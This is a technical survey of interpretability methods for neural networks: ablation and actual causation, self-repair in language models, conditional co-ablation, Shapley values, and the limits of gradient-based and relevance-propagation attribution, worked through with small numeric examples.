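A circuit search that keeps only components whose removal changes the output can miss components that act early in a chain. One published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, contained a sequence-detecting feature with nothing feeding into it. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal values that a second network has learned to pick out. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activity as the output to explain, and found earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, then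 to increasing lists. The new search also returned features for citations, which may reflect the test texts more than how the model counts.

### Testing a cause under a contingency

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the but-for test but run it under a *contingency*, in which some other variables take values that they didn't actually have. Simplified slightly, an event is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

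1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some contingency, changing the event changes the outcome, while the contingency alone does not.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the second condition.

If we drop rule B as the contingency, the model answers "yes" with rule A (1.14) and "no" without it (−4), so A is an actual cause of the "yes". B is also an actual cause, with dropping A as the contingency. C isn't, because no combination of the other rules gives "yes" with C and "no" without it.

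Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, is stricter and lets the experimenter freeze other variables only at their actual values. This handles preemption. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so we freeze "Billy's rock hits" at "no" and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then doesn't break, so Suzy's throw is a cause. In the three-rule model, however, the answer stays "yes" when we remove A and freeze B at its actual strength. Under this definition, A and B together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

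Halpern concedes that there is no known way to prove one definition right. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) calls this family of definitions by far the most influential and notes that dozens of papers try to improve on it.

A related measure, the *degree of responsibility*, grades causes instead of only accepting or rejecting them. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the event decisive. A and B each get 1/2, because the experimenter has to drop one other rule first. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the measure with elections. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

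Checking contingencies requires many runs. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a full test of one head would have to consider dropping every possible set of the other 143, which is about 10⁴³ sets. Testing only pairs takes 10,296 joint runs per prompt, but misses any function that three heads can each perform alone. Better algorithms can't remove the problem in general. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues prove that deciding causation under the definition with three conditions belongs to a class believed to be harder than NP-complete problems.

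Special structure in a model can reduce the computation needed. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that Halpern's stricter version takes only polynomial time in fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how failures combine. In an ordinary fault tree, a second failure never undoes the effect of the first, whereas dropping a second component from a network sometimes does. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) saves runs by limiting in advance which variables the experimenter may suspect or freeze.

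### Self-repair in language models

A 2022 study of the indirect-object task found attention heads in GPT-2 small that act as backups. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the replacement.

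In the paper's examples, after a layer was removed, one later attention layer contributed more while the others hardly changed. Some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the token the model is about to choose now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds 1.0 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3.

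Nobody knows why training produces self-repair. The 2022 study suggested dropout as the cause, but this Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks a component, which would favor models that can compensate for the loss.

Self-repair also occurs when a single head is dropped. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports a test of every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens, focusing on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The model compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but imperfectly, so dropping them still caused a small, noticeable change. Because of this change, dropping one component at a time still has some use in models that repair themselves.

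The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small gives the clearest numbers. Three *name-mover* heads copy the right name to the output, and the researchers behind the 2022 study identified eight backups. The *margin* is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports how much each group of heads contributes to it directly, before and after zeroing the name movers:

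| | Intact | Name movers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Dropping the three heads that contribute nearly all of the margin lowers it by only 0.28. The backups' contribution triples, rising by 1.11, which fits the usual explanation that they take over. But the contribution of the other 133 heads shifts by slightly more, 1.16. The heads' contributions don't add up to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute.

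Part of that shift probably comes from reduced suppression. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines two heads that lower the scores of names the model already favours. Once the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress, and they account for 39 per cent of the self-repair in that paper's measurements.

### Conditional co-ablation

To find backups, an experimenter can drop the known heads first and then look for heads that have become more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a score called CoAx. Let S be the *primary set*, here the three name movers, and u a candidate head. With z for the intact logits and a subscript for whatever is dropped:

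growth(u) = E(z_S − z_{S,u}) − E(z − z_u)

The first term measures the effect of dropping u when S is already gone, and the second measures its effect in the intact model. E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Variance is a sensible choice because it is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

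In the three-rule model, the squared change in score can replace E. With A as the primary set, B's effect rises from 0.26 to 4.5, so its square grows by 4.5² − 0.26² ≈ 20.2. C's effect goes from −0.6 to −1.5, so its square grows by 1.5² − 0.6² = 1.89. B's growth is larger, so B is correctly ranked as A's backup.

A short proof shows why scores from the intact run can miss a backup altogether. Suppose the model's logits are:

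z = base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

Here q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it has been removed, b is the backup's activity, and w is the push towards the right answer. A second candidate, n, doesn't appear in the formula. In the intact model, b and n are both 1.

- With q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Dropping b changes nothing, and the derivative with respect to b is (1 − q)w = 0. The same is true of n, so any score based on a head's own activity, derivative or single-drop effect gives the two candidates the same value.
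- With q = 0, the bracket equals b. Dropping b now removes w completely, while dropping n still changes nothing.

The proof covers only information about each candidate separately, so comparing heads with one another could still reveal backups in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, this nearly works. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gives a 93% chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (an AUC of 0.93).

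CoAx reached an AUC of 0.941, against 0.603 for dropping heads one at a time. Ranking by the first term of the score alone gave 0.758, so much of the gain comes from subtracting the importance a head already had. The procedure took 283 runs per prompt for 141 candidates, in addition to the intact run. The ranking is less impressive at the top, where only four of the first eight heads and six of the first twenty were documented backups.

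One objection is that any sufficiently damaging removal might activate the same heads. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, size of the output change and depth. When these sets replaced the name movers as S, the AUC fell to 0.40 on average, below chance, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed.

The other objection is that the test is circular, because the 2022 study identified the backups by their direct effects after the name movers were removed, which is close to what CoAx measures. The researchers therefore built a second list using only attention patterns, weights and intact contributions. On the five heads in that list, CoAx scored 0.983 and single drops scored 0.444. Three of the five were already on the documented list, but this is still good evidence that the result isn't just a product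 of the original labels.

Normalisation did not cause most of the backups' growth, unlike in the three-rule model, where the divisor produces it. With the normalisation scales frozen, the backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983.

### Freezing the backups

A head that grows in importance may still contribute little to the repair. To test this, the researchers dropped the name movers and froze the eight documented backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that the backups couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.72. Like freezing "Billy's rock hits" at "no", freezing the backups reveals an effect of the name movers that the plain drop hides. It also shows that these eight heads account for only part of the repair, because on average the model still prefers the right name by a wide margin.

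Freezing CoAx's top eight heads caused a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads (with a wide spread of 0.37). But a large loss doesn't show that the frozen heads are backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup.

The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. CoAx scores agreed with the repair measured by freezing in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, dropping the primary set together with heads selected by CoAx always did more damage than dropping it with random heads. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.7 times that of random heads, compared with 6.9 times for the same gradient-based method, which uses only the intact model.

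### Interactions between heads

Dropping the three name movers and eight backups separately removes 0.67 of the margin in total, while dropping all eleven together removes 1.30. A joint drop shows the redundancy in a single run, but only if the experimenter already knows which heads to drop. It also doesn't show which of those heads depend on one another.

Interaction terms do show this, but computing them takes many more runs. Eleven heads have 2,036 possible interactions, one for every set of two or more. CoAx avoids listing them, because the change in a candidate's effect when S is removed exactly equals the sum of all the interactions between that candidate and members of S. In the three-rule model, B's effect rises from 0.26 to 4.5 when A is removed, so their interaction is 4.24. With three heads in S, there are seven such terms, and terms with opposite signs can cancel.

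*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measures each head's interaction with the rest of GPT-2 small by patching in both directions. Each original prompt is paired with one in which no name repeats. Copying a head's value from the paired prompt into the original shows how much the model loses without the head's normal value, and copying the other way shows how much the head can restore alone.

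Removing one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, causes a drop of only 0.29, but restoring it produces a gain of 2.58. Rule A behaves the same way. Removing it from the intact model causes a drop of 0.9, while restoring it after both A and B are gone produces a gain of 5.14, and the difference is again 4.24. Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern: removing them does damage, but restoring one alone has almost no effect, because it works through other heads that are still altered. Ranking heads by removal therefore undervalues those with backups, and ranking by restoration undervalues those that only work in combination.

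Their results also complicate the account of the eight backups. Three of the four that most resemble name movers have nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. Another backup's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and one switches from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Some of the disagreement with *Conditional Co-Ablation* may come from the replacement values, since that paper used zeros. The other backups may also compensate for whichever one is dropped.

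Interactions can even make a larger removal less harmful. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the margin fell by 4.75 when they replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit, but by only 3.68 when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

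### Shapley values

A component's Shapley value is its average effect over every order of adding the components. With the empty model's output set to 0, rule A adds 2, 2, 0, 0.9, 5.14 and 0.9 in the six possible orders, an average of 1.82. The table compares the three rules' Shapley values with the earlier measures:

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single drop | 0.9 | 0.26 | −0.6 | 0.56 |
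| Single drop, divisor frozen | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Shapley value | 1.82 | 1.50 | −1.93 | 1.4 |

The Shapley values add up to the full output because they split each interaction equally among its members. A gets its single-drop effect of 0.9, half of its interaction with B (4.24), half of its interaction with C (−0.9) and a third of the three-way interaction (−2.24):

0.9 + 2.12 − 0.45 − 0.75 = 1.82

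The Shapley values measure how much credit each rule deserves for the output when no particular set of other rules is taken as given. They don't predict the result of any experiment, and in this model removing A from any set of rules never changes the score by 1.82. They also depend on the convention for the empty model. Setting its output to 1.5 instead of 0 would lower all three values by 0.5.

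If we calculate Shapley values from the answer instead of the score, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" or an empty model as 0, A and B get 1/2 each and C gets 0. These values match the rules' degrees of responsibility, but the two measures can differ. In the 11–0 vote, each voter's Shapley value is 1/11, because the shares must add up to 1, whereas each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

Shapley values give credit to redundant components that dropping one component at a time misses, but they don't show that the components are redundant. A model that added three independent terms of 1.82, 1.50 and −1.93 would have the same Shapley values as the three-rule model, yet dropping its first two terms together would change its output by exactly the sum of their separate effects.

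## How gradient-based attribution differs, and where it fails

Dropping components one at a time takes a separate run for each, and testing combinations takes many more. *Gradient-based attribution* avoids nearly all of these runs by using derivatives of the intact run's output to estimate what a removal would do.

The derivatives come from a *backward pass*. After a forward pass, the program works back from the output, using the chain rule to find how fast the output would change with each internal value. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every component and takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass.

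### From slopes to estimated removals

The *plain gradient* is the slope itself. In the three-rule model, the slope with respect to a rule's strength is its vote minus the output, v − y. Rules A and B both vote +2, so both have a slope of 0.6, although A is twice as strong. The plain gradient measures sensitivity to a small change in strength, not how much of the output depends on the rule.

*Gradient times change* multiplies the slope by the size of the change that a removal would make. Dropping a rule takes its strength from s to 0, so the estimated prediction change is s(v − y). The derivative with respect to a multiplier on the rule's strength, set to 1 in the intact run, gives the same number:

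| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.6 | 0.6 | −5.4 |
| Gradient times change | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.54 |
| Actual drop | 0.9 | 0.26 | −0.6 |

By size, the estimates rank C first and the actual drops rank A first.

*Attribution patching* applies gradient times change to activation patching. If a component has the value a on the original prompt and a′ on a contrasting one, and ∇M is the gradient of the output measure M at a, then:

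estimated prediction change = (a − a′) · ∇M

Two forward passes give the activations of all components, and one backward pass gives their gradients. *Edge attribution patching* applies the same method to the connections between components.

*Integrated gradients* replaces the slope at a with the average slope on the straight line from a′ to a. When only one component moves, the average slope times the distance is exactly the change in the output, so the method gives 0.9 for rule A. But it needs a forward and a backward pass at every point sampled on the line. The usual form moves many components together and divides the joint change among them. Moving A and B together assigns 3.6 to A and 1.8 to B, which add up to 5.4, the effect of dropping both. Integrated gradients can therefore credit redundant components that dropping one component at a time would miss.

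Gradient methods avoid the runs, but they still need a replacement value, a′, which the literature on gradients usually calls a *baseline* or *reference*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists it among five choices that define an attribution and that papers often leave unstated.

### Curvature

The actual effect of dropping a rule is s(v − y)/(1 − s), so gradient times change captures only a fraction 1 − s of it. The fraction is 40 per cent for A, 70 per cent for B and 90 per cent for C, a large enough difference to rank C above A.

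The shortfall comes from curvature. As A's strength shrinks, so does the divisor, and each remaining bit of strength matters more. If m is the multiplier on A's strength, the slope is:

0.36 / (0.4 + 0.6m)²

The slope rises from 0.36 at m = 1 to 0.73 at m = 0.5 and 2.25 at m = 0, averaging 0.9, but the gradient method uses 0.36 for the entire removal. With the divisor frozen, the output is linear in the multipliers, so gradient times change gives 1.2, 0.6 and −0.4, the same values as dropping the rules.

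Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the same error in language models. For a change δ in a component's value, they write:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives. For rule A, the first term adds 0.216 to the estimate of 0.36. The remainder is the rest of the geometric series 0.36 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …), which sums to 0.9 in total.

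Correcting for the first term gives 0.576 for A and −0.594 for C, so C still narrowly ranks first. Splitting the removal into two steps and recalculating the slope and curvature halfway gives 0.76 for A and −0.60 for C, which puts A first.

A program can compute δᵀHδ without building the whole matrix, using about three times the compute of a backward pass. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a *reliability score*, where a higher value means a less reliable estimate. The scores for A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the true errors are 1.5, 0.43 and 0.11 times the estimates. The score ranks the rules correctly but understates A's error.

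Most of the curvature in language models also comes from what happens downstream of a component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature left errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction. Their multi-step correction reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B with five steps. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models of that size.

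Researchers knew about the problem before they could explain it this way. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an R² of only 0.27 between the estimated and measured effects of connections. The estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects, which is the opposite of the error for rule A. In the example the paper plots, the slope flattens on the way to the replacement value instead of steepening.

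### Saturation, products and repeated content

*Saturation* is an extreme case of curvature. Suppose a score of 10 comes entirely from one component, and the logistic curve converts that score to a probability of 0.99995. Dropping the component lowers the score to 0 and the probability to 0.5. But the curve's slope at 10 is 0.000045, so multiplying the gradient by the change in score gives an estimated fall of 0.00045, about 1,100 times too small.

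Measuring scores instead of probabilities avoids this at the output, but attention heads also contain a softmax. When one position already has nearly all the attention weight, a small change to its attention score hardly moves the weights, although a large change would. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as a source of false negatives in attribution patching. It recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for what follows. False negatives also arise when a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel. For those, the paper zeroes random parts of the backward pass so that the effects don't always cancel.

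Gradients can also count the same effect twice. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* gives the example of an attention score, which is the product of a query and a key that both depend on the same input. If the input is 3, the query is 4 × 3 = 12 and the key is 5 × 3 = 15, then the score is 180, and setting the input to zero changes it by 180. The product rule gives a slope of 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120. Multiplying this by the input change of 3 gives an estimate of 360, twice the actual change.

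Each half of that slope is the effect through one factor with the other held fixed, and each half alone accounts for the full 180. Dividing the gradient by 2 gives the exact effect in this example, but it is only a rough correction in a real model, because one component may affect the query much more than the key. Integrated gradients gives the exact effect here without this correction, because the average slope between 0 and 3 is 60, and 3 × 60 = 180.

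The same paper proves that gradients almost vanish when the positions a head attends to carry the same content. Take a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose contents are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Lowering the first position's attention score shifts weight to the second, which has the same content, and the output stays at 1. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to position j's attention score is:

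sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Positions with the same content have the same g, so their differences are zero, and those with different content add almost nothing because they have almost no weight. Removing both of the first two positions would take the output to 0.

Exact removal of one score fails here too, for the same reason that dropping rule A alone doesn't flip the answer. In the paper's experiments, every input contained this pattern, on average between 65 and 1,200 times, depending on the model and dataset.

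Its method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), flattens the softmax during the backward pass to estimate the effect of removing several scores together. With the paper's setting, weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, so the third position has enough weight to stop the slope from vanishing. GIM also halves the gradients of products and freezes the normalisation scale. According to the paper, the flattening assumes that a change always affects all the interacting scores, which may be false for a particular component.

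### Maps that survive randomised weights

Much of the distrust of gradients comes from image models, where the gradients for each pixel form a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and compares the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes when the network loses everything it learned, it can't be evidence of what the network learned.

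In a linear model, plain gradients easily pass the test of whether attributions change when the weights do, because the gradient of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂). The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it moves back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with a coarser map. A second test compares attributions from a network trained on correct labels with those from one trained on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested in 2018 fully passed both tests.

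*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) corrects the 2018 results by showing that they depend on the images used. When a picture contains a single object, the edges that even a random network responds to are often on the object that a trained network uses, so we should expect the two networks to produce similar maps. The paper tested images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed on these images, so the test no longer gave a reason to prefer one over the other.

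Recent replications still find the problem in some methods. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a classifier of leaf diseases by randomising its layers cumulatively from the output backwards. The table gives the rank correlation between the original and new maps, where 1 means the same ranking of pixels:

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
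| And the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Replacing the final classifier with a random one stops the network from connecting what it detects to a disease, yet most of the SmoothGrad map remains. This is good evidence that the map depends heavily on the image's structure, though the check covered only 40 images of apple leaves and one network.

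*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) distinguishes the map from the backward calculation that produces it. The paper treats that calculation as a set of weighted paths through the network and measures how much their distribution changes. When all the weights were randomised, one type of map for a vision transformer kept a correlation of 0.454 with the original, although the paths had changed about as much as between two random networks. So the calculation depended on the learned weights, but much of that dependence was lost when the paths were summed into one number per pixel. This explains the failure but doesn't help someone who sees only the map.

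### Remove-and-retrain tests

The ROAR benchmark was the other influential criticism of this period. In 2018 and 2019, its creators reported that plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation identified important pixels no better than random choice. When they deleted the pixels that a method ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy fell no more than when they deleted random pixels. Only some methods that combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image did better.

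This result is weaker evidence than the failed sanity checks. ROAR deletes evidence against a class last, so the retrained network can still learn from it, and a method that correctly identifies such evidence can score worse than random. The retrained network may also use features that the original did not use. ROAR's results are a reason to test the rankings further before trusting them, but they don't establish that the rankings misdescribe the original network.

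### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. They consider questions about how a model behaves near an input x, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores for all features add up to the output for x minus the average output for the baseline.
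- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP is a removal-based method, so the theorem isn't only about gradients.

An example with one feature shows the main idea. Let x = 1 and the baseline be 0. One model outputs x. Another outputs 4x up to x = 0.5 and 3 − 2x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so no one can tell from the score alone which way the output will move. Linearity extends the example to models with more features, because the other features can contribute nothing.

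The formal result concerns any rule for choosing between two possible behaviours from the scores alone. *Specificity* is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* is the lowest among models with the second. The theorem states:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for both. The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary in a neighbourhood of x, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near x with suitable piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this requirement, but linear models don't.

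SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the two properties in the theorem, and those properties limit what anyone can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe the theorem as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The plain gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to a *sufficiently small* change. Single drops aren't complete either, since the changes for the three rules add up to 0.56 instead of 1.4. They still don't answer the question in the example, because setting x to zero changes both models' outputs by 1. Finding out what happens at x = 1.1 requires running the model at that value. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated evaluation once the question is precise.

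A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice if trained networks rarely behave like the second model. The paper therefore tested neural networks on eight datasets, using attribution scores to judge whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The theorem is a strong objection to treating a positive score as advice to increase a feature, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless for other purposes, such as selecting components for an exact test.

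### Relevance propagation and leave-one-out

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) also works backwards in one pass, but it distributes the output score instead of calculating ordinary slopes. Each value passes its share to the values that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. Researchers disagree about how to do this in attention heads. AttnLRP divides the credit equally between the attention weights and the content they multiply, while the older CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the credit to the content.

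You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, object that equal splitting depends on how a programmer groups a calculation. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, they compare two groupings:

| Grouping | Credit for 2 | Credit for 3 | Credit for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Both groupings compute the same function, but the scores for 2 and 4 swap between them. *Leave-one-out*, which drops one input feature at a time, gives each number a score of 24 under both groupings. You et al. found that scores also depended on how the function was written in two versions of a small digit classifier that computed the same function. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79.

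They then tested the methods on BERT, an older language model, with single sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). The deletion gap is the difference between removing the least and the most relevant words first, and a larger gap is better:

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
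| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

You et al. conclude that passing credit through the softmax is a major source of error, because CP-LRP skips this step and agrees better with leave-one-out on SST. On IMDB, the difference is negligible.

I don't think agreement with leave-one-out can settle the dispute. On full reviews, both LRP versions have about twice the deletion gap of leave-one-out. A long review often repeats its verdict, so dropping one word may change little, and leave-one-out can miss words that matter together. The dependence on grouping is a more serious objection, because two programs that always give the same output shouldn't need different explanations. Even so, AttnLRP did well in the GIM paper's tests on larger language models, where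 it sometimes had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than GIM.

### The case for gradients

The main advantage of gradient-based attribution is that it takes less computation. On one pair of prompts, patching each of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections takes about 32,000 altered runs, whereas attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The difference grows with the size of the model and the number of prompts. Patching every connection exactly is impractical for large models, so an imperfect estimate is often the only practical option.

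The estimates are also often close to the results of ablation, particularly on simple tasks. The three-rule model suggests why. Its gradient misses a share s of a rule's true effect, which is 60 per cent for the rule with most of the strength but would be 1 per cent for a rule with a hundredth of it. Most components of a large network each have a small effect, so the slope usually changes little as one is removed. The largest errors may therefore fall on the components that matter most. *AtP* recommends checking for missed effects by patching random groups of the components that the gradients rank low.

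A few exact runs can also correct many estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They measure a small sample of components exactly and add the median error to the estimates for the rest. If five sampled estimates were too low by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.5, they would add 0.03 to the estimate for every unmeasured component. They use the remaining runs to measure the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same time measuring only the components with the largest estimates.

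Errors in the gradient estimates also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues used exact measurements on a few prompts to learn each component's typical error and correct for it, which reduced the error in average effects on a factual-recall task by 75 to 79 per cent. Estimating the averages from those exact measurements alone was 6 to 15 times worse than combining them with gradients.

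Corrected gradients also do well at finding circuits. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the next-best method with results on every task, a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Ordinary edge attribution patching scored 0.93 and random selection 0.27. Exact patching of every connection was feasible only for the smaller models:

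| Model and task | Exact patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 2.47 |

An estimate can beat the exact measurements here because the benchmark tests whole circuits, while exact patching measures each connection separately and misses redundancy. But CPR gives higher scores to circuits that outperform the full model. A CPR of 2.13 means the circuits preferred the right answer about twice as strongly as the model did, averaged over circuit sizes. On CMD, which scores circuits by how closely they match the full model, GIM performed about as well as the integrated-gradients version. GIM is therefore very good at finding components that help with a task, but there is weaker evidence that it finds everything affecting the output.

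In the search for backup heads in GPT-2 small, comparing the right two states of the model mattered far more than measuring the effects exactly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares each candidate head's effect before and after dropping the primary heads. Estimating those effects with gradients instead of exact re-running barely changed the AUC, from 0.941 to 0.938. Methods that used only the intact model scored between 0.58 and 0.67, whether they relied on gradients or on actually dropping single heads. The gradient version still requires dropping the primary heads, but it doesn't need two more runs for every candidate.

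### Models trained to predict interventions

Another way to avoid the runs is to train a model to predict their results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on the outcomes of real interventions. In the patching task, the trained model predicted whether the answer to a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" would change, and to what, if internal values were copied in from a prompt such as "Rome is the capital of". In the input task, it predicted how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint such as "Hint: B" were removed.

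The model under study was Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of predictions that matched the real outcome exactly:

| Predictor | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's advantage over Llama as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own computations. But the fine-tuned copy starts with the same weights as the model it describes, so its internal values are likely to fit the task better. That would explain the result without any broader capacity for introspection.

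Unlike a gradient, a trained predictor has no formula for when its estimate should be accurate. More than a third of the patching predictions were wrong, and training the predictor required examples from real interventions. Li and colleagues say that people using such predictions in high-stakes settings must check them with more rigorous methods, including explicit counterfactual experiments on the model.
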